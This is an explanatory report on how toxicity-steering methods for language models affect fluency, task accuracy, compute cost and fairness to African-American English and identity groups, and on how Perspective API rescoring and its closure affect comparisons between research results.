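Perplexity figures from different papers may not be comparable. Ko and colleagues list SASA at 11.1 (with β = 100) and DExperts at 32.4, which makes SASA look much more fluent. But unsteered GPT-2 large scored 6.6 in their experiment and 25.5 in the one that produced the DExperts figure. Relative to its own baseline, SASA raised perplexity by 68%, DExperts by 27% and RAD, also at β = 100, by 14%. These ratios are only a rough guide, because whatever lowered the baseline may have affected steered text differently.

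### What human raters noticed

Raters judged DExperts' detoxified text as fluent as GPT-2's, despite its higher perplexity. In the sentiment experiment, when DExperts steered negative prompts towards positive text, raters found the result more fluent than GPT-2's, although its perplexity was again higher. They may have been responding partly to the more pleasant content.

Welbl and colleagues asked raters whether continuations were comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt. Every method scored 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1 on the first two questions. Consistency varied more:

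| Method | Consistency with the prompt |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.92 |
| PPLM | 0.96 |
| Output filtering | 0.93 |
| Strictest data filtering | 0.90 |
| Data and output filtering | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.94 |

The largest difference from the standard model was four points, in PPLM's favour. The paper's main text lists this gap under grammaticality, apparently by mistake. However, the researchers removed PPLM's most repetitive texts before the rating, so the scores are weak evidence of how often its output becomes repetitive.

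Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a clearer loss of relevance and fluency. They steered GPT-2 medium with four methods and had it continue the first halves of 100 tweets. Crowdworkers compared each 30-token continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2. More than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic, and the crowdworkers rated text from every method except DAPT as less fluent.

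One of those methods was output filtering, which picks the least toxic of ten texts. Because GPT-2 wrote all ten without steering, the lower rating suggests that selecting for a low toxicity score can by itself lead to poorer text.

The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The tweets used as prompts are less like the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and half of them contained features of African-American English, where quality fell more. Xu and colleagues also attribute some of the loss to training the guides on online comments. They did not test DExperts, so their results do not contradict its good fluency rating.

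The evidence on GeDi is mixed. Krause and colleagues' raters found no loss of quality, but in that experiment the model always produced the most probable token. Xu and colleagues sampled from the 50 most probable tokens, which makes odd choices more likely. Liu and colleagues' raters also found GeDi's text much less fluent and relevant than DExperts' when both methods steered positive prompts towards negative text.

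Xu and colleagues also measured how well steered models predict text that people have already written. PPLM roughly doubled GPT-2's perplexity on one set of harmless tweets. GeDi's usual strength, an exponent of 30, gives almost no probability to some ordinary human word choices. This made perplexity almost infinite, so Xu and colleagues lowered the strength to 0.3 for this test. Ratings of generated text cannot reveal this problem, because they cover only words the model chose.

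### The trade-off on newer models

Saglam and Kalogerias tested RAD at several control strengths on newer base models, using challenging prompts and a temperature of 0.1. The table also includes TIDE.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, Llama 3.1-8B | Perplexity, Llama 3.1-8B | Expected maximum toxicity, Qwen3-4B | Perplexity, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.572 | 3.5 | 0.341 | 4.3 |
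| RAD, β = 10 | 0.425 | 3.7 | 0.275 | 4.4 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.240 | 4.5 | 0.174 | 5.2 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.167 | 6.1 | 0.129 | 7.1 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.098 | 17.0 | 0.084 | 22.4 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.078 | 30.0 | 0.072 | 47.2 |
| TIDE | 0.184 | 5.2 | 0.144 | 4.2 |

The first reductions in toxicity raise perplexity only slightly. On Llama, β = 10 cut toxicity by a quarter and raised perplexity by 3%. Raising β from 100 to 500 lowered toxicity by only another 0.09 and increased perplexity fivefold. TIDE did well on Qwen, where perplexity did not rise. On Llama, it performed about as well as RAD at β = 75, which had a toxicity of 0.194 at the same perplexity.

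At a temperature of 1, TIDE had the highest perplexity of the methods tested on GPT-2, at 14.0 compared with 7.7 without steering. On Qwen, RAD at β = 50 lowered perplexity from 7.6 to 6.5. The drop probably reflects a narrower choice of tokens and does not show that steering improved the writing.

SASA's advantage over RAD also depends on the prompts and the steering strength. On Llama 2 7B with non-toxic prompts, the two methods reached almost the same expected maximum toxicity (0.146 for SASA and 0.143 for RAD), but SASA had higher perplexity (7.3 versus 6.4). With challenging prompts, SASA at its strongest setting had lower toxicity than RAD at about the same perplexity, but RAD had lower toxicity at a perplexity of about 6.8.

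Dong and colleagues measured fluency with a score based on n-grams, or short word sequences, where higher is better. On harmful requests from SafeEdit, the more thorough version of DSCD lowered the score on all four models, including from 7.33 to 6.87 on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 7.22 to 6.03 on Mistral 7B. These drops seem at odds with their conclusion that DSCD preserves fluency. Against the automated attack PAIR, however, the faster version barely changed Llama's score, which was 7.64 compared with 7.65 without DSCD. Such scores mainly detect repetition, so a series of similar refusals could lower them even if no single answer is badly written.

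*CausalDetox* reports a similar pattern to RAD's. Perplexity stayed stable at moderate strength and worsened only when the researchers steered many attention heads strongly.

### Effects on facts and tasks

Fluent text can still be wrong or unhelpful, and few steering papers test for this. Dong and colleagues compared three models with and without DSCD on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 19.4% to 20.4% on an uncensored Llama 2, from 43.1% to 48.0% on Qwen2 and from 6.0% to 11.0% on Mistral. An improvement is plausible because DSCD borrows part of its design from a method for reducing false statements. But the percentages are consistent with samples of about 200 questions, and with samples that small, differences of this size could be due to chance.

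Results were similar on ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, DSCD slightly raised the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. In the comparison with SafeDecoding on Llama 2 7B Chat, the scores are consistent with a sample of only 49 prompts. If that was the sample size, DSCD's two-point drop represents one answer, while SafeDecoding's 16-point drop represents eight and is a more convincing sign of harm.

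Diaconescu and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Methods that act before generation were the least accurate. Methods that steer during generation, including the variant of DExperts, balanced accuracy with matching users' preferences better than methods that act after generation. Accuracy was not clearly related to how well a method matched those preferences.

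Such tests matter because readers' impressions of short texts can miss large changes in ability. When Welbl and colleagues applied their strictest filter to the training data, raters' grammaticality scores stayed at 0.98. But accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9% on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. Training on less data caused this loss, so steering may not have the same effect. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which trains models on detoxified text, measures task accuracy alongside perplexity and variety.

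### Time, memory and queries

DExperts runs three models for every token. The table gives the time Liu and colleagues measured for each 20-token continuation on one graphics processor. The memory figures are estimates for the models' weights alone and assume four bytes per parameter, which matches the 3.1 GB that Ko and colleagues measured for GPT-2 large.

| Method | Parameters, including the base model | Estimated memory | Seconds per continuation |
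|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 0.77 billion | 3.1 GB | 0.09 |
| DExperts, small pair | 1.02 billion | 4.1 GB | 0.19 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 1.48 billion | 5.9 GB | 0.24 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 1.55 billion | 6.2 GB | 0.25 |
| GeDi | 1.13 billion | 4.5 GB | 0.28 |
| DExperts, large pair | 2.32 billion | 9.3 GB | 0.33 |

The medium pair seems the best choice here, since it matched the large pair's perplexity and toxicity with about a third less memory. The relative overhead falls as the base model grows. A pair the size of the smallest one would add less than 4% to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, if it shared that model's vocabulary.

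PPLM took 25.4 seconds per continuation, about 270 times as long as unsteered GPT-2. The full test needed 250,000 continuations per method, which at these speeds takes about 23 hours for DExperts with the large pair and more than 70 days for PPLM. Liu and colleagues therefore tested PPLM on only a tenth of the prompts.

SASA avoids running a second model. In Ko and colleagues' test on Llama 2 7B, generation took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD. SASA needed slightly more memory than RAD (17.3 GB versus 16.7 GB). The comparison puts RAD at a disadvantage because the researchers did not reuse its earlier computations, which is the main way RAD is designed to save time.

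DSCD needs no second model either, and Dong and colleagues report that it takes about 2% more time on average. In their measurements on the uncensored Llama 2, however, DSCD cut the time from 66.0 to 56.5 seconds in one comparison and raised it from 65.9 to 69.5 seconds in another. Differences in response length may explain some of this variation.

TIDE needs no trained guide but has to generate and score many texts. With Llama 3.1-8B, it took an average of 9.0 seconds per challenging prompt, compared with 1.0 second for RAD. A few very toxic prompts needed many rounds and raised TIDE's average, while its median was 3.3 seconds. TIDE generates all the texts in a round together, which saves time but does not reduce the number of texts to score.

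As published, TIDE completes at least one round before it checks whether to stop. With Llama, it therefore needs toxicity scores for at least 17 texts, even when the first continuation is harmless. Without steering, only 0.3% of the mostly neutral BOLD prompts led to a toxic continuation, so checking the first continuation before starting would avoid nearly all of these queries on BOLD. Saglam and Kalogerias needed so many queries that the Perspective API team raised their quota.

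## Does detoxification harm text by and about minority groups?

Detoxification can make a language model worse at handling text by and about minority groups. Two studies from 2021 found that the decline was larger for African-American English (AAE) and for text that mentions certain identity groups than for comparable text. Neither tested DExperts, and the later evidence on DExperts covers only gender.

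Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so they also stand to gain from less toxic models. But detoxification harms text by and about them because classifiers mistake some harmless text for abuse, and steering methods learn from the same kind of data as the classifiers.

### Why classifiers make this mistake

#### Identity words

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined early toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of all comments.

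About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample were toxic. Bayes' rule then gives a rough estimate of how often comments containing a given word were toxic.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
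| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

A classifier becomes more accurate on these comments by treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity, but it then makes mistakes when gay people describe themselves. The classifiers could in principle have used the surrounding words to tell toxic uses from harmless ones, but Dixon and colleagues think the data had too few harmless examples for the classifiers to learn this.

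#### Dialect

African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared it with White-aligned English (WAE), which uses words more typical of white Twitter users. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, a score of 0.95.

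The researchers trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The first classifier flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive WAE tweets. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of WAE tweets as abusive.

The first classifier's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on WAE tweets (87.5%). Both AAE figures can be true only if at least 88% of the AAE tweets in the test data were labeled "offensive". The tweets came from a Twitter search for terms on a hate speech list, so they were a poor sample of how people use the dialect.

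Some of the labels were probably wrong as well. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether AAE tweets could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were "yes". That share fell to 33.1% when the workers saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and to 30.1% when the researchers asked them to consider the author's likely race. The extra information may have corrected misunderstandings, but three-quarters of the workers were white, and it may also have made some of them reluctant to seem prejudiced.

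The bias extends beyond these two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five classifiers tended to label AAE tweets abusive at substantially higher rates.

Friendly insults within a group cause similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes scored the tweets of prominent American drag queens for toxicity. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use mock insults to prepare each other for hostility, and a classifier that processes only the words cannot detect that purpose.

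### How steering passes the bias on

The expert and anti-expert in DExperts can learn the same associations. In the Wikipedia figures, "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. If the two small models reproduced these frequencies regardless of context, a control strength of 2 would reduce the word's probability relative to a neutral word by a factor of more than 150.

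The real effect should be much weaker in harmless sentences because both models condition on the preceding text. After "He came out to his parents as", the expert would also give "gay" a high probability, so the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the word would be closer to 1. How much this helps depends on how many such sentences the training comments contain.

Small effects on dialect can add up over a sentence. Suppose a model has an even chance of choosing an AAE form or a WAE form at three points, and the anti-expert makes each AAE form look twice as typical of toxic comments as of non-toxic ones. At a control strength of 2, the chance of the AAE form falls from 50% to 20% at each point, and the chance that all three stay in AAE falls from 12.5% to 0.8%. The model would then shift away from the dialect its user had chosen, even though none of the words were offensive.

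The comments used to train DExperts come from a Jigsaw competition about this problem. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released a large set of comments labelled for references to identity, along with metrics for comparing a classifier's scores across groups. DExperts trained its expert and anti-expert using only the division into toxic and non-toxic comments, which does not correct the imbalance.

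### What happened to GPT-2

Xu and colleagues used comments from the same competition to detoxify GPT-2 medium with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. To compare perplexity by dialect, they used AAE tweets and WAE versions of the same tweets, so the two sets had the same meaning. For text about minority groups, they collected 1,000 tweets that mentioned them. They used Perspective to remove toxic tweets. This may have led them to underestimate the harm, because it would also have removed harmless tweets that Perspective misjudges.

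PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms, so the damage was uneven.

Unsteered GPT-2 already had about three times as high a perplexity on AAE as on WAE, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's control strength ω. A reader would not find AAE output 400 times worse, though. Perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a word a probability near zero, so a few AAE words may account for much of the increase.

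The main perplexity comparison used GeDi at a strength of 0.3 instead of the usual 30, so its results apply to much weaker steering than developers would normally use.

Crowdworkers also compared the text generated from 50 AAE and 50 WAE prompts with unsteered GPT-2's. Every detoxification method produced less toxic text, but quality was consistently lower after AAE prompts. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. In one example, GeDi continued an AAE sentence about a man disrespecting a woman with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

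Xu and colleagues attribute these losses to the biased associations in the training data. They base this explanation on earlier studies of such data and did not test it by retraining the steering components on corrected labels. The components may also have handled AAE badly because they had seen little of it. This explanation is less convincing for identity terms, which are common in online comments.

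Xu and colleagues warn that such losses may force AAE speakers to switch to WAE to get good results, and that a model that avoids discussing certain groups can add to the stigma around them. They mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### What happened when DeepMind filtered training data

Welbl and colleagues tested the models they had trained on Perspective-filtered web pages. They measured loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about people from four American ethnic groups.

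Filtering can introduce a disadvantage that the standard model did not have. The standard model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for text about women. It also raised the loss more for text about the three minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The largest increase was on text about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best.

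The standard model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, so its perplexity was about 2.1 times as high on AAE. Filtering widened this gap. Only 0.07% of the documents in the standard model's training data were in AAE.

These results concern training on filtered data, not steering, but they support Xu and colleagues' account because the same pattern appeared with a different model, method and source of text.

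#### A gap that human raters did not see

Welbl and colleagues also had the models continue tweets in each dialect. They scored the continuations with Perspective, and people rated 100 of them for each combination of model and dialect, again from 0 (non-toxic) to 1 (toxic).

| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Standard | 0.72 | 0.59 |
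| Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating | Standard | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored text generated from AAE prompts as more toxic than text generated from WAE prompts, both before and after filtering. Human raters found about the same toxicity for both dialects. One likely reason for the difference is that the models continued AAE tweets in AAE, whose toxicity Perspective overestimates. It gave 27.9% of the original AAE tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets.

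The human test was too small to rule out a real difference. With standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, it could have missed a gap of nearly 0.1. The two measures also differ because only toxicity probability depends on the worst continuation.

The human ratings also show a benefit. Users who speak African American English (AAE) would see less toxic text from the filtered model, although it handled their dialect less well.

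Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the standard model to 30.2% after the strictest filtering. One of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear. Lowering the scores further could therefore suppress harmless mentions of gay people.

### Why a small loss does not prove fairness

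Output filtering can remove nearly all text about a group while hardly changing the model's loss. Welbl and colleagues proved this with a short argument. Suppose a program generates a text x, accepts it with probability c(x) and otherwise tries again. The resulting probability of x is:

P(new) = P(base) × c(x) / Z

Z is the average acceptance probability, so it is at most 1. If the filter accepts every text with at least a probability of ε, it follows that:

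P(new) ≥ ε × P(base)

Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives an upper limit on the increase in loss:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 4.6 / 100, or 0.046. A filter that accepted every text about men but only 1% of texts about women would reduce the share of the model's texts about women from half to about 1%. Yet it would raise the loss on a 100-token text about women by at most 0.046. By comparison, the strictest training-data filter raised loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic web pages.

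The limit is so low because the filter makes one decision per text, and the calculation spreads its effect over all the tokens. The limit does not apply to GeDi and DExperts because they can lower the probability of a word at every step, which also helps explain how GeDi's perplexity could rise so far.

A large difference in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small difference does not show that a method is fair. Xu and colleagues reported no separate perplexity for output filtering and treated it as unchanged, but their crowdworkers found that filtered text was also worse after AAE prompts.

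### Does DExperts have the same problem?

DExperts was trained on the same competition comments as the methods that Xu and colleagues tested, so it probably has a similar effect on AAE and identity terms. The size of the effect may differ, because DExperts samples only from words to which the base model assigns a fairly high probability.

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, tested DExperts for gender bias. They took 175 prompts with gendered words from RealToxicityPrompts and made a second version of each by swapping the gender. The table shows each method's difference in perplexity between the two versions, and that difference as a share of its overall perplexity. UDDIA is the researchers' own method.

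| Method | Perplexity | Gender gap in perplexity | Gap as a share of perplexity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 24.6 | 5.50 | 22% | 0.714 |
| DAPT | 32.6 | 6.35 | 19% | 0.526 |
| PPLM | 35.0 | 10.46 | 30% | 0.709 |
| DExperts | 30.8 | 6.26 | 20% | 0.197 |
| UDDIA, toxicity only | 22.8 | 2.84 | 12% | 0.283 |
| UDDIA, toxicity and gender | 22.7 | 3.10 | 14% | 0.100 |

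Yang and colleagues conclude that detoxification worsens the gap between groups. This is clearly true of PPLM. For DExperts, the gap rose by 14% while overall perplexity rose by 25%, so the gap shrank slightly relative to perplexity. The difference in toxicity between the two genders hardly changed, from 20.6 percentage points for GPT-2 to 20.0 for DExperts.

In another comparison, the researchers used Regard, a classifier that estimates how favourably a text portrays a person, and found that DExperts increased social bias. On the 175 prompts, however, the Regard gap rose only from 0.81 to 0.87, so the evidence that DExperts worsens gender bias is weak. These tests do not cover dialect.

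### Possible remedies

#### Better data and labels

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance in their training data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the overrepresented identity terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments in length, because short comments were more often toxic. On a test set of invented sentences about different identities, half of them toxic, the classifier's AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. When they added the same number of random passages instead, it fell to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments stayed almost the same.

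This approach takes little effort because nobody has to label the new text. It works for a known list of words, but dialect is harder to reduce to a list.

Sap and colleagues recommend telling annotators the likely dialect of a text's author. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that this can sometimes bring out annotators' prejudices instead of suppressing them. The survey also describes a method that uses GPT-3 to convert tweets from AAE into WAE to find and correct doubtful labels.

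Even with accurate labels, a classifier can learn to associate a dialect with abuse if the two often occur together in its training data. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) instead uses adversarial training, which discourages the classifier from relying on signs of dialect even when the labels are biased. These remedies were designed for classifiers. A fairer classifier should make steering fairer, but researchers would need to test this separately because steering can amplify small errors.

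#### Reducing toxicity and bias together

UDDIA steers against both problems at once. It temporarily changes only the constants that a neural network adds inside each layer, leaving the much larger set of other weights alone. Generation works as follows:

1. Before generation, the program finds the directions in the model's word vectors that correspond to male and female words.
2. At each token, it checks how strongly the model's preferences are tied to either gender. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it adjusts the constants until the difference is small enough.
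3. It also adjusts the constants to lower the score of PPLM's toxicity classifier.
4. If the finished text has too high a perplexity, it starts again and changes fewer layers.

On the 175 prompts, the joint version of UDDIA had half the toxicity probability of DExperts, with lower perplexity. Adding the gender objective reduced the Regard gap from 1.14 to 0.24 but did not reduce the perplexity gap, which was already 2.84 with the toxicity objective alone. UDDIA took about 0.70 seconds per token, compared with 0.10 for DExperts.

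The method needs a list of words for each group it is meant to protect, and the joint test covered only two genders. Yang and colleagues also show why reducing bias alone is not enough. Without the toxicity objective, their method described a Black person as a "plantation manager", which reverses a stereotype but is still offensive.

#### Examples that people can edit

*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) replaces the expert and anti-expert with two searchable collections of comments, one toxic and one non-toxic. For each position in each comment, it stores the next word and a vector representing the text before it. During generation, it finds the 1,024 positions in each collection that best match the current text and turns the words that followed them into probabilities, giving closer matches more weight. It then combines both sets of probabilities with the base model's predictions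 using the DExperts formula.

With GPT-2 large, Goodtriever had a toxicity probability of 0.04, compared with 0.02 for DExperts. Its perplexity was practically the same, and it generated text in 43% less time.

People can change the collections without retraining a model, which might make detoxification fairer. If steering suppressed a harmless AAE expression, a developer could delete the mislabelled comments responsible and add harmless examples. This benefit is still only a possibility, because Pozzobon and colleagues' comparison with DExperts measured toxicity, fluency and variety, not fairness. Very small collections would probably work poorly, because the generated text became less varied when the toxic collection had fewer than 500,000 tokens.

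### Newer models

Current models still handle AAE worse than mainstream American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models favored standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. The strongest trigger was negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

Part of the cause may lie in the filters applied to training data and the reward models used after the main training. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters disproportionately remove AAE from training collections, where it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers use to train language models towards answers that people prefer. The reward models matched human preferences less often for AAE, with accuracy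 4% lower on average, and frequently gave AAE text lower scores. A method such as RAD could pass on this bias if its reward model had it.

None of this isolates the effect of safety training, and one experiment points the other way. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version whose safeguards had been removed. In the version without safeguards, accuracy on AAE questions fell by only 1%, but the style of the answers changed more in response to the dialect. Safety training may therefore reduce some differences in treatment while increasing others.

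Steering can also help models match a user's dialect. The researchers who tested the six open models found a direction in the models' internal activations that corresponds to dialect and shifted the activations along it. This improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative they tried, and largely preserved fluency in standard English.

### Guard models and other languages

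Many developers now check text with guard models, language models trained to recognise unsafe content. Sabadin and colleagues tested three of them, along with an ordinary toxicity classifier and a word list, in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies condemning a hateful remark, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The table shows results for two of the guard models.

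| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Larger guard models were much better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine languages. Average AUC in those languages rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. AUC in Arabic and Hindi stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, so the gap between languages grew.

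Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages had the same true error rate of 10% and 100 test sentences each, the gap would average 9.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard's gap of almost 70 points in missed hate is far too large to be due to chance. The absolute error rates are a less certain guide to normal use, because the guard models were built to judge chatbot requests and the test sentences were deliberately difficult.

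The Hindi results also show why false positives alone are a poor measure of fairness. Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language tested, but only because it flagged few Hindi sentences of any kind. A steering method guided by such a model would rarely interfere with ordinary Hindi, but it would also give Hindi speakers little protection from hate speech.

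## What happens to the results when the scoring service changes or closes?

When Jigsaw updates Perspective API, the same text can receive a different toxicity score, so results from different years are no longer comparable. Researchers can correct for this by having the service score all the texts again, but only until it closes on 31 December 2026.

### The same text with new scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, and users could not keep using an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring texts that other researchers had published. RealToxicityPrompts had 21,744 toxic prompts when it came out in 2020. In February 2023, Perspective rated only 11,676 prompts in the dataset as toxic. The paper describes this as a fall of 49%, but its counts give 46%.

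The full sentences changed even more. The highest and lowest score bands, which had started with 25,000 sentences each, now held 5,228 and 48,600.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a prompt containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78, perhaps because the older model did not detect swearwords inside longer words. These examples come from a list of the largest changes, so they may not be typical. Even if the classifier has improved, its new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

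Jigsaw ran a mailing list for updates but told subscribers that it could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice.

#### Effects on a public ranking

HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranks language models on many tests, including one that uses RealToxicityPrompts. Its maintainers scored each model's text when they added the model and did not rescore it later. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking, where first place is the least toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd.

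The model jumped 12 places, although its share of toxic continuations fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. After rescoring, all the models from 23rd to 34th place had shares between 9.0% and 10.1%. Each model wrote five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, so chance alone could reorder models this close together. The least toxic models hardly moved in the ranking.

### Why a copied baseline can flatter a new method

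To save time, researchers often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers and score only their own method's text. If Perspective now gives the same text lower toxicity scores than it did then, the new method gets an unfair advantage.

The table shows expected maximum toxicity for GPT-2 large on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts experiment. Both columns give scores for the same generated text. The 2023 figure for UDDIA comes from Pozzobon and colleagues, and the other 2023 figures come from Deng and Raffel's rescoring.

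| Method | Original score | 2023 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.527 | 0.384 | −27% |
| UDDIA | 0.332 | 0.236 | −29% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | −33% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | −36% |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | −37% |

Suppose a team in 2023 developed a method exactly as good as DAPT. Perspective would give its text an expected maximum toxicity of 0.270. If the team compared this with the 0.314 reported for DExperts in the 2021 paper, its method would seem 14% less toxic than DExperts, although it would be 34% more toxic with both texts scored in 2023. A method that did nothing would seem to cut expected maximum toxicity by 27%, because the team would compare its 2023 score of 0.384 with the unmodified model's 2021 score of 0.527. It would also seem to halve toxicity probability, from 0.520 to 0.257.

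No single conversion factor can correct old results, because the scores of different methods fell by different amounts. UDDIA's lead over GeDi shrank from 0.031 to 0.006, while DExperts' lead over UDDIA grew from 0.018 to 0.035. The order of the five methods stayed the same, which gives some support to the older comparisons. The two 2023 rescorings took place separately, so a gap as small as 0.006 is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

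The version also affects how large a method's benefit appears. On the same text, DExperts' cut in toxicity probability grew from 75% to 92%.

#### Outdated labels on the prompts

Rescoring only the continuations leaves the prompts with their old labels, and papers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If those labels date from 2020, the toxic group includes about 10,000 prompts that the newer version of Perspective scores as non-toxic.

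Suppose three toxic prompts lead to maximum scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and two non-toxic prompts lead to 0.4 and 0.2. The group averages are 0.67 and 0.30. If rescoring moves the prompt that led to 0.5 into the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.75 and 0.37, although no continuation has changed. Pozzobon and colleagues found this pattern when they rescored both the prompts and the continuations of five older models. The increase was largest for toxic prompts.

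They recommend that researchers publish their generated texts with the date of scoring, and that anyone making a comparison rescore the older texts. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest a fixed control set of texts. The maintainers would score this set each time they add a model, and rescore every model if the control scores had changed. Both recommendations depend on the service still being available.

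### The closure

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool and because its mission has shifted to other problems. It stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits after February 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool.

Teams that already have access to Perspective can use it to score text until the end of December. At one request per second, scoring the 250,000 continuations in a standard test takes just under three days, so a last comparison with DExperts on Perspective's scale is feasible.

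The closure affects a large body of research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective by searching three databases and following citations. Besides the papers on language models, 83 compared Perspective with other classifiers or tested it on labelled data, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 18 examined its weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's popularity partly to its convenience, since it was free and responded in about a tenth of a second. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM adopted it, researchers also needed it to compare their results with earlier ones.

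Some website operators are already turning to general language models. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users of its Perspective plugin are advised to use AI-based moderation instead. A forum can switch fairly easily because it only needs decisions about new posts, whereas researchers also need new scores to be consistent with those from years ago.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, along with the annotation guidelines. With the models, researchers could run a fixed version themselves and keep scoring new text. Jigsaw's closure notice contains no offer to release either.

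### What the score archive can and cannot do

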